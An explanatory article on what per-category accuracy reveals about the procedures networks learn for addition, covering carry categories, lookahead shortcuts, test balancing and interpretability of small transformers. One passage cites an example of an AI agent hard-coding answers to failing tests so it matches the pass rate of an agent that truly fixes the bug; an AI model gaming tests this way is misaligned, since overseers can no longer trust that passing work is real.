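# What per-category accuracy shows about the mechanisms neural networks learn

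## What is per-category accuracy, and why might it reveal a mechanism?

Per-category accuracy is the share of questions that a machine-learning model answers correctly in each category of a test, where a category is a subset of questions defined by a stated property. For example, someone studying how a model adds numbers might score sums that need a carry separately from sums that do not. The list of a model's accuracies, one for each category, is its accuracy profile.

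A per-category accuracy profile shows where a model fails, and researchers often also read it as a sign of how the model arrives at its answers. If a model gets every sum without a carry right and every sum with a carry wrong, a natural conclusion is that it has learned to add digits but not to carry. This kind of inference is attractive because it requires only the model's answers, so people can make it even when only the developer can inspect the model's internals. Addition is convenient for studying the inference because people know the correct procedure exactly and can work out in advance what answers an incorrect procedure would give.

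### Networks, tests and mechanisms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples and gradually changes the parameters so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. People specify how the network learns but not what procedure it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally.

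Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so it produces the answer from left to right, one token at a time. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compared Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models, which give every digit its own token, with Llama-3, which usually puts three digits in one token. The worked example below assumes one digit per token.

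A test set is a collection of questions with known answers, normally questions that were not in the network's training data. Accuracy is the fraction of these questions that the network answers correctly.

A mechanism is the procedure that a network's internal computation carries out on an input. Two networks can give the same answer to every question in a test and still have different mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that researchers who study mechanisms do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The informal definition above is good enough for addition, because the candidate procedures are simple to state.

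A sub-skill is a part of a task that a network could learn or lose separately. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, divides addition into adding the digits in each position and carrying a one where necessary. He also notes that sums fall into "natural subsets" according to where a carry occurs. These carry categories look promising for studying mechanisms because they separate sums by the sub-skills they require, so a network that lacks one sub-skill should fail in some categories and not in others.

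### Column addition and the problem of writing from the left

The schoolbook method adds two numbers column by column, from right to left. In column i, it adds the digits aᵢ and bᵢ and the incoming carry rᵢ, which is 0 or 1. It writes the last digit of the total, (aᵢ + bᵢ + rᵢ) mod 10, and carries 1 to the next column on the left if the total is at least 10, or 0 otherwise.

Since the incoming carry can add at most one, the two digits alone usually settle what goes out. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, use the standard names for the possible cases:

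- A generate column has digits that sum to 10 or more. It sends out a carry whatever comes in.
- A kill column has digits that sum to 8 or less. It sends out nothing whatever comes in.
- A propagate column has digits that sum to exactly 9. It sends out a carry if one comes in, and otherwise does not.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 generate, 45 kill and 10 propagate. A run of propagate columns is a carry chain, or cascade, and a carry that enters at its right-hand end passes through every column in it. If a carry leaves the leftmost column, the sum has one more digit than the numbers added, which is called overflow.

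Column addition runs from right to left, while a transformer writes from left to right. For example, 546 + 453 = 999, but 546 + 454 = 1000. The questions differ by one in the units, but the answers differ in every digit and in length. A model that must answer straight away has to output a first digit of 9 or 1 before it has written anything about the units. It could work out the carry internally, since all the digits of both numbers are available from the start, but it has to do so before it writes the first digit. A model that can write out its working beforehand has an easier task, because it can add the columns in the usual order and then copy the result.

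Networks can therefore learn shortcuts in training. One is a lookahead rule, which estimates the incoming carry from a fixed number of lower columns. Such a rule goes wrong only when every column it inspects is a propagate column. Kim and No calculate that, for random digits, the chance of this is 10⁻ʷ when the rule inspects w columns, which is one in ten for one column and one in a thousand for three. On ordinary sums, a short lookahead can therefore look like a rule that computes carries exactly.

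### Four procedures and what each predicts

Consider only the first digit of a three-digit sum, in cases without overflow. Four procedures that a network might have learned are:

- **Ignoring carries.** Add the two hundreds digits and write the result.
- **Lookahead with a coin flip.** Inspect the tens digits as well. If they sum to 10 or more, add one; if they sum to 8 or less, add nothing; if they sum to 9, add one or nothing at random.
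- **Lookahead with a no-carry default.** The same, except that a tens sum of 9 always counts as no carry.
- **Full carrying.** Work out the carry from the units upward.

The rules do not all give the same first digit for 246 + 155. In the units, 6 + 5 = 11, so the column generates a carry. In the tens, 4 + 5 = 9, so the column propagates the carry. Adding it gives 10, which leaves a 0 and carries 1 to the hundreds. There, 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 401. Full carrying gives the correct first digit, 4, while ignoring carries gives 2 + 1 = 3. Both lookahead rules find a 9 in the tens but ignore the units, so they cannot determine whether to add a carry to the hundreds. The coin flip gives 3 or 4 with equal chance, and the no-carry default always gives 3.

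Repeating this exercise for four of the five categories of sum that Baeumel and colleagues use gives a predicted profile for each procedure. Each figure is the percentage of sums on which the procedure gets the first digit right.

| Procedure | No carry, no nine (231 + 124 = 355) | Direct carry from the tens (252 + 163 = 415) | Carry cascading through a nine (246 + 155 = 401) | Nine, but no carry (256 + 142 = 398) |
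|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring carries | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lookahead, coin flip | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Lookahead, no-carry default | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full carrying | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No two rows are the same, so the profile would be enough to tell these four candidates apart. A single overall score would distinguish them much less clearly. If the tens and units digits are random, a carry reaches the hundreds in 49.5% of sums, so ignoring carries gets 50.5% of first digits right. Lookahead with a coin flip gets 95%, and lookahead with a no-carry default gets 95.5%. The two lookahead rules differ by half a percentage point overall, but by fifty points in each of the categories with a nine.

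### What a profile can support

Some categories in the table distinguish the procedures better than others. Every procedure scores 100% on sums with no carry and no nine, so success on them doesn't show which one a network has learned. The direct-carry category exposes a network that ignores carries, but it cannot separate the other three procedures, even with ten thousand more sums. Sums with a nine and no carry can separate the no-carry default from the coin flip. On ten such sums, a network using the default will get every first digit right, while one using the coin flip has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

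In general, a profile supports a mechanism only to the extent that rival mechanisms predict a different profile. If the rivals would produce the same scores, a good fit with the favoured mechanism gives no reason to prefer it.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, state formally that a metric does not identify a property, such as a system's strategy, if two systems receive the same value but differ in that property. They discuss AI agents that act in an environment, not arithmetic. In one of their examples, two agents each repair a piece of software until it passes all the tests provided. One agent hard-codes answers to the failing cases and the other corrects the underlying fault, but both have the same pass rate. Behavioural scientists call this equifinality, meaning that different routes lead to the same outcome. A per-category accuracy profile is also a metric, but it consists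 of several numbers. It identifies more than the overall score does, though it may still not distinguish some mechanisms.

It therefore matters a good deal which rival rules a researcher considers. Even full carrying, with its perfect row, has an unlisted rival, a lookahead rule that inspects the two columns to the right. A three-digit sum has only two columns below the hundreds, so this rule always gets the first digit right, and no set of three-digit sums could distinguish it from full carrying. Longer numbers can, as in 2446 + 1555 = 4001. The hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so a two-column rule has no basis for choosing between 3 and 4 as the first digit.

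Another omitted rule is the lookahead rule that carries by default when it meets a nine, which Baeumel and colleagues suspect one of their models uses. This rule predicts 100% accuracy in the first three categories and 0% in the last, so a researcher who left out the last category would mistake it for full carrying.

A single argument can sometimes deal with a whole family of rival explanations, so they don't have to be added one by one. Take any rule that ignores the units and adds a carry with some probability q when there is a nine in the tens. It is right on a fraction q of the cascading sums and a fraction 1 − q of the sums with a nine and no carry. If the hundreds and tens digits are distributed alike in the two categories, the two accuracies add up to 100% whatever q is. The coin flip (50 and 50), the no-carry default (0 and 100) and the carry default (100 and 0) are special cases.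 If a network scored 80% in both categories, no rule in this family could explain it, and some information about the units would have to be reaching the first digit. The accuracies of the language models that Baeumel and colleagues tested add up to more than 100%.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hold experiments that alter a network from the inside to the same standard as test scores. They observe that disabling a component may change the output in a way that is consistent with several accounts of what the component does. They want researchers to state the proposed operation first and derive predictions that competing accounts do not share.

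A profile also has a more modest use as a guide to where to look for a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends this role, drawing on philosophers of science who consider behavioural data indispensable for sketching a plausible mechanism. A profile near 100/100/50/50 would give a researcher good reason to search the network for a signal from the tens column, even if it did not prove that the network used a one-column lookahead.

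### Per-digit accuracy and exact match

The table scores only one digit. Per-digit accuracy is the share of answers in which a given position is correct, while exact match counts an answer only if every digit is right. If each of ten digits is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time. This falls to about 82% for twenty digits and about 37% for a hundred. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent and there is no self-correction, then all t steps are right with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, this probability drops below one half at the 69th step.

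Even when per-digit accuracy is the same, exact-match accuracy is lower for categories with longer answers. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will score 97% on three-digit answers and 82% on twenty-digit answers. The gap arises because longer answers have more digits to get wrong, but it can look like a missing sub-skill.

Independence is an assumption, and real errors sometimes cluster. If a model gets each of ten digits right 99% of the time, its exact-match accuracy can be anywhere from 90%, if no two errors fall in the same answer, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of answers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found both roughly independent errors and clustered ones when they had large language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, add numbers of up to 100 digits. The roughly independent errors were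 slips at "close carries", where a column's total is 9 or 10 and being off by one can flip the carry. The probability of getting a sum with n close carries right was near (1 − p)ⁿ, where p here is the chance of a slip at each close carry. The clustered errors came from misalignment. A model that shifts one number by a place turns 555555 + 123456 into 5555550 + 123456 and writes 5679006 instead of 679011, getting most of the digits wrong at once. Sinha and colleagues found another source of clustering in a task of keeping a running total. Models became more likely to err once the preceding text contained their own earlier errors, although models that reasoned in writing first did not show this effect.

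Whether a category can distinguish two mechanisms also depends on how answers are scored. The fifth category of Baeumel and colleagues contains sums such as 236 + 125 = 361, where the units carry into the tens but the tens don't carry into the hundreds. All four procedures in the table get the first digit right, so first-digit accuracy can't distinguish them. Exact-match accuracy can identify a network that ignores carries, because it writes 351. The other three procedures all write 361, because a lookahead rule applied to the tens digit detects the carry from the units, as full carrying does.

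## How should test categories be defined and balanced?

The property that defines a category determines which mechanisms its score can distinguish. Categories can group questions by difficulty (how hard people or models are likely to find them) or by structure (what a correct procedure has to do to reach the answer). Sums with the same number of carries can differ greatly in structure.

For example, 55555 + 55555 = 111110 and 44445 + 55555 = 100000 both have five carries. In the first sum, every column generates its own carry, so a rule that uses only the next column to the right gets every digit correct. In the second, only the units column generates a carry, and the other four columns each sum to 9 and pass it on. The first digit of the answer depends on the units column, five places away, so the same rule can't determine it.

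A category called "five carries" would contain very few sums of the second kind. A column that receives a carry sends one out if its digits sum to 9 or more, which is true of 55 pairs of digits, and only 10 of those pairs propagate. If all the digits are random, about 45% of five-digit sums with five carries have no propagate column above the units, and about one in 900 has a chain of four. A one-column lookahead that defaults to no carry would get 45% of the category right. If it defaulted to a carry, it would get every sum right, because every column in these sums sends one out. A model could therefore score perfectly on the sums with the most carries without using any column beyond the neighbouring one.

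### The number of carries as a difficulty scale

The number of carries became a measure of difficulty because carrying is hard for people. According to *Word problems*, a review of what makes arithmetic questions difficult, children and adults are slower and make more errors on 14 + 9, which requires a carry, than on 11 + 12, although both equal 23.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, used this scale to test 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, including versions of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. To find out whether models fail where users would expect them to, they surveyed people and chose the measure of difficulty that best matched people's expectations. For addition, this was the number of carries, which they converted into the percentage of people expected to fail. Three example sums, with one, three and nine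 carries, received values of about 35, 65 and 99. When they divided the sums into 30 equal-sized bins along this scale, accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, although the correlation was weak for the BLOOM models.

Binning sums by their number of carries was reasonable for a study of human expectations, but it reveals little about mechanisms. The numbers had between 1 and 100 digits, and each extra column with digits from both numbers adds about half a carry on average. Sums with many carries were therefore also long, with more digits to line up and write. A model that carried perfectly but sometimes lost track of which column it was on would also do worse in the higher bins.

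In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) derive a formula that predicts accuracy from the length of a task and has no term for carries. Its two fitted parameters are what they interpret as a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 across eight repetitive tasks. The formula fitted well in many cases, but results deviated from it systematically in some, and it failed completely in one. Where such a formula fits, a steady decline in accuracy as difficulty increases is no reason to think that the model lacks a particular sub-skill.

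Length is not a perfect measure of difficulty either. Bie and colleagues found that models were sometimes better at adding longer numbers than shorter ones, and that GPT-5 did best when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Counting carries gives them all the same weight, even though they differ. Many of the errors Bie and colleagues found were at close carries, which make up about 20% of columns. A column with 9 + 9 also carries, but a small error in its total would not remove the carry.

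Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared human measures of difficulty with estimates based on the answers of thousands of language models. They made these estimates using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Most human measures correlated only weakly with these estimates. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

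Difficulty estimated from models better predicts which questions models will fail, but it cannot explain why they fail. If a category contains the questions that most models get wrong, low scores are expected whatever procedure the models use. A structural category is more useful for explaining failures because a researcher can define it before seeing any answers and work out what each candidate procedure would score on it.

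### How often each kind of sum occurs

A natural test set contains questions as they normally occur. For addition, researchers often take this to mean numbers with uniformly random digits, although the digits in prices and populations are not uniformly random.

With such digits, 45% of columns kill a carry, 10% propagate it and 45% generate one. Two digits can sum to s in s + 1 ways when s is at most 9, so of the 100 possible pairs, 10 sum to 9, 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 have smaller sums, and the remaining 45 have larger sums. *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (2012) gives the chance that two random digits in base b generate a carry as (b − 1)/2b, which is 45% in base 10 and 25% in binary.

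Each column above the units may also receive a carry. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) discusses John Holte's result that the carries form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. When two random numbers are added, a column produces a carry 45% of the time if it receives none and 55% of the time if it receives one. The chance of a carry is therefore 45% from the units column, 49.5% from the tens and 49.95% from the hundreds, and it approaches one half in higher columns. Adding two random 100-digit numbers therefore produces about 50 carries.

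Sums without any carry become rare as the numbers get longer, because every column must sum to 9 or less. For random n-digit numbers, the probability of this is 0.55ⁿ, which is 17% for three digits, 5% for five and 0.25% for ten. If the first digit of each number cannot be zero, the probability for five digits falls to about 4%.

Long carry chains are even rarer, because the chance that a given run of w columns all propagates is 10⁻ʷ. Collecting 100 examples with a chain in five particular columns would take about ten million random sums. Kim and No tested chains of at least 28 columns in 32-digit numbers, which occur in roughly 5 out of every 10²⁸ random sums, so no natural test set would contain one.

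### A test that a lookahead rule can pass

These frequencies affect the test used in AdderBoard, a contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs. Contestants in 2026 competed to build the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers. To qualify, a model needed at least 99% exact-match accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. The checking program also tested each model on 10 edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains.

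Suppose a model writes its answer from left to right and uses a lookahead rule that inspects the next w columns. The answer has up to 11 digits, and the rule is exact for the lowest w + 1 because they have at most w columns to their right. For each of the other 10 − w digits, the chance that all the inspected columns propagate is 10⁻ʷ, and in that case the rule is wrong about half the time.

With three columns, this gives 7 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 0.35% of sums wrong, or a score of about 99.65%. With two, it gives 8 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 4% wrong, or about 96%. Adding the risks slightly overstates the number of wrong answers, because one long chain can make several digits of the same sum wrong. The exact scores are 99.67% to 99.69% for three columns and 96.2% to 96.4% for two, depending on how the rule guesses. The table gives exact results for a rule that assumes no carry.

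| Columns inspected | Digits at risk | Random pairs right | Wrong answers expected in 10,000 | Reaches 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 64.9% | 3,514 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 96.4% | 357 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 99.69% | 31 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 99.97% | 2.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 99.998% | 0.2 | Yes |

The pass mark therefore rules out one-column and two-column lookahead but not three-column lookahead. Even a perfect score on the random pairs would leave some doubt, because a five-column rule would get all 10,000 right about 80% of the time, and a four-column rule about 7% of the time.

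The edge cases expose these rules much better, but they hardly affect the score. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a contest with the same mix of 10,000 random pairs and 10 edge cases. A model needs 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010 to qualify. A three-column rule would get about 9,969 of the random pairs right, so it could qualify even if it failed every edge case.

Edge cases also work best in pairs. Any rule in the table would fail on 9999999999 + 1 because it would miss the carry. A rule that defaults to a carry would get this sum right by luck but fail on 9999999999 + 0.

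One AdderBoard entry with 777 parameters scored 99.69%, the same score a three-column rule that defaults to no carry would get. This may be a coincidence, since about 31 errors of any kind would give that score. If the model used this rule, every error would fall on a sum with a chain of at least three columns, so breaking down accuracy by chain length could test the explanation.

The calculation does not apply to a model that writes the units first, because such a model can work out each carry from the digit it has just written, without lookahead. A column has carried if the written digit is smaller than the sum of the two digits above it. For example, a column with 4 and 5 has carried if the model wrote 0, but not if it wrote 9. AdderBoard allows this format, and *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a 57-parameter model that reads and writes numbers in reverse and answers all 10,010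 questions correctly. To succeed on long chains, this model only needs to work out one carry at a time.

### Stratified sampling and reweighting

A stratified test set includes a chosen number of items from each category, so it has enough rare sums. For addition, a researcher can build these items directly. For example, to make a sum in which a carry passes through three columns, the researcher picks a generating pair of digits for the lowest column, propagating pairs for the three columns above it, and random pairs elsewhere.

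Outside arithmetic, some categories can have too few items. Zhou and colleagues also tested models on questions about nearby cities, divided into 100 bins by the city's popularity. They took up to 50 questions from each bin, but some bins had fewer, so the final set contained 2,341 questions instead of 5,000.

Stratifying a test set changes the overall score, because that score depends on how common each category is. The earlier example was the first digit of a three-digit sum without overflow. When the tens and units digits are random, the tens column kills any carry in 45% of sums and generates one in 45%. The tens digits sum to 9 with a carry from the units in 4.5% of sums, and to 9 without one in 5.5%. A one-column lookahead that guesses at random when the tens digits sum to 9 scores 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% in these four categories. It would average 75% on a test with equal numbers of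 each category, and 95% on a test that keeps their natural proportions.

Reweighting recovers the natural score from the stratified one. The researcher multiplies each category's accuracy by its natural frequency and adds the results:

0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 100 + 0.045 × 50 + 0.055 × 50 = 95.

Uncertainty about the accuracy on a rare category has little effect on the reweighted score. If the accuracy on cascading sums were off by ten points, the score would change by less than half a point.

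Reweighting works only if the items within each category are typical of it. If the cascading category contained only sums such as 199 + 101 and 299 + 101, the model's accuracy on them might differ from its accuracy on cascading sums in general, and multiplying by 4.5% would not correct for the difference.

Neither average is a good substitute for the profile. The lookahead with a no-carry default scores 100%, 100%, 0% and 100%, so it also averages 75% on the balanced test. A balanced test has enough sums with a nine to measure the difference between the rules, but averaging the categories hides that difference.

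### Balancing one property and matching several

Categories with the same number of items can still differ in other ways. In addition problems, the digits in a column that sums to 9 or less average 3, while those in a column that sums to 10 or more average about 6.3. Sums without carries therefore contain smaller digits on average than sums with many carries, and their answers never gain an extra digit. If a model is worse at sums with carries, it may have trouble with carrying, with large digits or with longer answers.

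Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested successive training stages of the language model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, balanced by the number of carries. This balancing prevents easy sums from dominating the test, but it cannot separate the effect of carries from that of length, because only sums of six-digit numbers can have five or six carries.

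Excluding problems after the test can also change the balance. When Dalton compared answers with and without written reasoning, he kept only the problems for which the model finished both responses within 2,048 tokens. This left 383 problems for the earliest stage and 291 for the last. The last-stage model often failed to finish six-digit sums, so its remaining problems probably included fewer long ones. This choice makes sense for Dalton's study of completed reasoning, but anyone comparing categories would need to recount the items in each.

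Matching goes further than balancing by keeping other properties the same across categories. Kim and No varied the length of the carry chain but gave every number 32 digits and every answer 33, so longer inputs or outputs could not explain a drop in accuracy on longer chains.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests the effect of a sum's layout separately from the effect of its carries. One test set contains numbers from 0 to 99 in the two-digit format that the small transformer saw in training, and another contains numbers from the same range padded with zeros to fill a three-digit layout. Two further sets contain true three-digit sums, one without a carry into the hundreds (241 + 320) and one with it (289 + 173). A drop in accuracy between the first two sets could not be due to the size of the numbers, and a drop between the last two could not be due to the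 layout.

Matching individual questions gives even tighter control. In experiments on the model's internal computation, Dalton used pairs of problems in which one carries into a chosen column and the other doesn't, selected so that the carry should affect only one digit of the answer. Such pairs would also be useful in an ordinary test. For example, the addends in 325 + 145 = 470 and 320 + 140 = 460 have the same hundreds and tens digits, and the answers differ only in the tens. If a model reliably gets the second right and writes 460 for the first, a missing carry is a much more plausible explanation than difficulty with large digits or long answers.

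However, matching has drawbacks. A researcher who wants carrying and non-carrying columns to have similar digits will tend to choose pairs such as 5 + 5 and 4 + 5. These produce close carries, where Bie and colleagues found many of the models' errors, so the comparison is fairer but accuracy may be lower than on typical sums. Matching on many properties at once can also leave so few possible questions, particularly with two-digit numbers, that a model may have seen most of them in training.

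### How many items each category needs

A category's observed accuracy is an estimate, because another sample of questions would give a slightly different score. If the questions are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals, a standard range of true accuracies compatible with an observed score.

| Observed accuracy | Interval with 100 items | Interval with 1,000 items |
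|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

Testing ten times as many items makes the interval about a third as wide when the score is not close to 0% or 100%. The number of items needed depends on how far apart the scores predicted by the rival explanations are. The 100 items per category that Baeumel and colleagues used are more than enough to separate a rule that scores 50% from one that scores 100%, but too few to separate 97% from 99%.

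Other studies have used similar sample sizes. Bie and colleagues tested 100 sums at each length, Raju and Netrapalli usually took 200 samples per point, and Kim and No used 500 sums for each chain-length category. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports Wilson intervals based on up to 100 sums at each length, and on 30 or fewer at some lengths for Grok 4. It adjusts the intervals for batching, since answers from the same batch may not be independent.

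The more categories a study compares, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. If 20 categories are equally hard and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 30 categories, it is 79%.

*Fixed-width addition transformer*, by the pseudonymous developer melephant, reports results for a one-layer model that adds four-digit numbers. The model scored 97.27% on sums without a carry, 100% on sums with one carry, 98.44% on sums with several, and 97.27% on carry chains. One could easily invent a mechanism that makes sums without carries harder than sums with one, so the gap between those scores is weak evidence for such a mechanism.

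The model card does not give the number of items. If the categories were the same size, the smallest number that fits these percentages is 256, which would mean seven errors without a carry and none with one. If the two categories were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. But four categories allow six pairwise comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a probability below about 0.8%. The difference might be real, but confirming it would require a fresh set of sums. Choosing the categories and comparisons before seeing the scores would also make a false alarm less likely.

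These intervals describe a single trained network and do not show how the results would vary if someone retrained the same design from a different random starting point. Testing one network on a million sums measures that network's accuracy precisely, but a claim about what networks of its kind tend to learn requires several training runs.

### Balancing the training set

Adding rare sums to a test set changes the measurement without changing the network. A network trained with those sums added to its training set may learn a different mechanism, so its per-category accuracy is not a more accurate measurement of the original network.

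Zarechnev used training data with extra carries because long carry chains are exponentially rare in random sums. An earlier version of his model learned addition from only about one in ten random starting points. After he raised the setting for carry-focused examples from 0.3 to 0.8 and changed how they were phased out, a 74-parameter version succeeded from all three starting points he tried. Because he made both changes, the result does not show how much the extra carries contributed.

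Training on one category may not help with the others. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten bins by difficulty for language models, trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the rest. Improvements carried over best to neighbouring bins. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

The choice of extra examples can also favour a shortcut. In random sums, a long run of propagate columns receives a carry about half the time, so a lookahead rule that always predicts a carry, or always predicts none, would be wrong on about half of them. If a researcher adds many sums like 99999 + 1 and none like 99999 + 0, a rule that always predicts a carry will do well in training and on any test built the same way. Both sets therefore need long runs that receive no carry.

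## What have carry categories shown about small networks trained on arithmetic?

Researchers can check whether an accuracy profile points to the right mechanism by studying small networks trained only on arithmetic. They can trace much of a network's computation and compare it with the mechanism inferred from the scores. Training takes minutes, so they can also change the network's design and see whether accuracy improves in a failing category.

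A transformer has one or more layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from other tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes that information. To find out what one of these parts contributes, researchers often use ablation. They replace the part's output with zeros or with its average over many questions, then check which answers get worse.

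### A one-layer network that fails on long carry chains

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It wrote its answer from left to right, straight after the equals sign. They sorted the training questions into three categories:

- **Base add** questions only require adding the digits in each column.
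- **Use carry** questions also require a carry from a column whose digits sum to 10 or more.
- **Sum nine** questions require a carry to pass through at least one column whose digits sum to 9.

They compared the categories by loss instead of accuracy. The loss on a digit is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct digit. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and rises as p falls.

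The network had low loss on sums such as 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, but high loss on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two. Every number was padded with zeros to five digits, so the difference in loss was not due to the questions' length in tokens.

The average loss for the sum-nine category did not reveal this failure. At the end of training it was below 0.001, while the base-add category had a loss of 0.021, so the hardest category looked like one of the easiest. Quirke and Barez warn that these averages are not very informative, because the categories differed so much in size. Only 6% of the training questions were sum-nine questions, about four in each batch of 64, and a batch may have contained no long chains. During training, the sum-nine loss fluctuated much more than the others. To explain this, Quirke and Barez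 had to split the category further, into sums with one nine and sums with a longer chain.

The contrast between 45 + 55 and 445 + 555 rules out some procedures without looking inside the network. A network that ignored carries would get both wrong, and one that handled all carries would get both right. The observed pattern could come from a lookahead rule that inspects two columns and defaults to no carry, or from a network that could handle any chain but had not trained on enough long ones. Quirke and Barez had already added long chains to the training data, which makes the second explanation less likely but still possible.

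### How three heads produce each digit

Quirke and Barez's account of the network's internal computation explains why practice did not help. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands digit, the network uses one head for each of three neighbouring columns:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
- Another head inspects the hundreds and detects whether the digits sum to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
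- The remaining head inspects the tens and detects whether the digits sum to 10 or more.

The MLP then combines the three results. It adds a carry if the hundreds digits sum to 10 or more, or if they sum to 9 and the tens digits sum to 10 or more. This two-column lookahead defaults to no carry in all other cases. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens digits both sum to 9, and the carry starts in the units. None of the three heads supplies the units digits at this step, so the MLP adds no carry and the network writes 0 in the thousands place instead of 1.

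Several observations support this account. As the network writes the answer, its heads attend to pairs of digits in neighbouring columns, moving from left to right. When Quirke and Barez ablated one token position at a time, only six positions mattered, and each mainly affected one digit of the answer. The network therefore seems to calculate each digit separately, without saving a carry for later.

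They also removed the heads one at a time and measured the loss on base-add questions. Removing either of the two heads that handle carries raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08. Removing the third head, which adds the digits, raised it to 3.7. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to giving the correct digit a probability of about 95%, 0.08 to about 92%, and 3.7 to about 2.5%. Guessing evenly among the ten digits would give it 10%.

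This result is strong evidence that the network needs the third head to add digits. It is weaker evidence about the other two heads, because base-add questions don't require carries. Quirke and Barez had not confirmed by experiment that the MLP stores the 60 combinations of results (10 × 3 × 2) that their account requires. They also had not worked out how the network calculates the first two digits of the answer, though it seems to use a somewhat different method for them.

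The account implies an error rate that can be compared with the network's overall rate. A two-column rule with a no-carry default fails when a column generates a carry and the next two columns both sum to 9. For random digits, the chance of this starting at a given column is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45%. In a five-digit sum, such a chain can start in the units, tens or hundreds, so the rule would get 1.35% of sums wrong. A later study, *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025), reported 12,621 errors per million questions, or 1.26%, for a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers. If the questions had random digits, long chains could account for nearly all the errors. The overall error rate doesn't show which default the network uses, though, because a two-column rule that defaults to a carry would get a similar share of sums wrong, 1.45%.

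Quirke and Barez trained another one-layer network from a different random starting point, with a different training algorithm and a plus sign at the start of each answer. It also handled carries through one column summing to nine but failed on longer chains. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a similar pattern in a one-layer network trained on random digits, without additional examples of long chains. The loss was noisiest for sums in which one carry leads to another. They attributed this to each head covering only three adjacent digits. Their formula for a correct answer digit also uses only three columns, so it would fail on 445 + 555.

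### Locating the carry in a network with perfect scores

The one-layer networks failed on one carry category, and researchers could try to explain that failure. Kruthoff studied two-layer networks that got every three-digit sum right, so their accuracy did not differ between categories. He therefore removed parts of the networks and measured which categories lost accuracy.

All his sums had totals below 1,000, and the networks in his main experiments produced all three digits of the answer at once instead of one at a time from left to right. He ablated two parts of the second layer, the final MLP and an attention head he called the decision head. The table gives the percentage of hundreds and tens digits that were still correct, averaged over six training runs.

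| Category | Hundreds, MLP removed | Tens, MLP removed | Hundreds, decision head removed | Tens, decision head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 90 | 95 | 52 | 31 |
| Carry from the tens only | 14 | 99 | 100 | 49 |
| Carry from the units only | 89 | 10 | 58 | 100 |
| Carries from units and tens, no nine | 14 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry from the units through a nine | 12 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

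Without the final MLP, the networks behaved much like the rule that ignores carries. They usually got a digit right if its column received no carry, and wrong if it did. In columns that should have received a carry, nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too low, because the networks had added the digits but left out the carry.

Removing the decision head had the opposite effect. The networks added a carry wherever one belonged, but often added one where none did. Accuracy on digits that needed no carry varied widely between runs, so an average such as 52% may combine runs that were nearly always right with others that were nearly always wrong.

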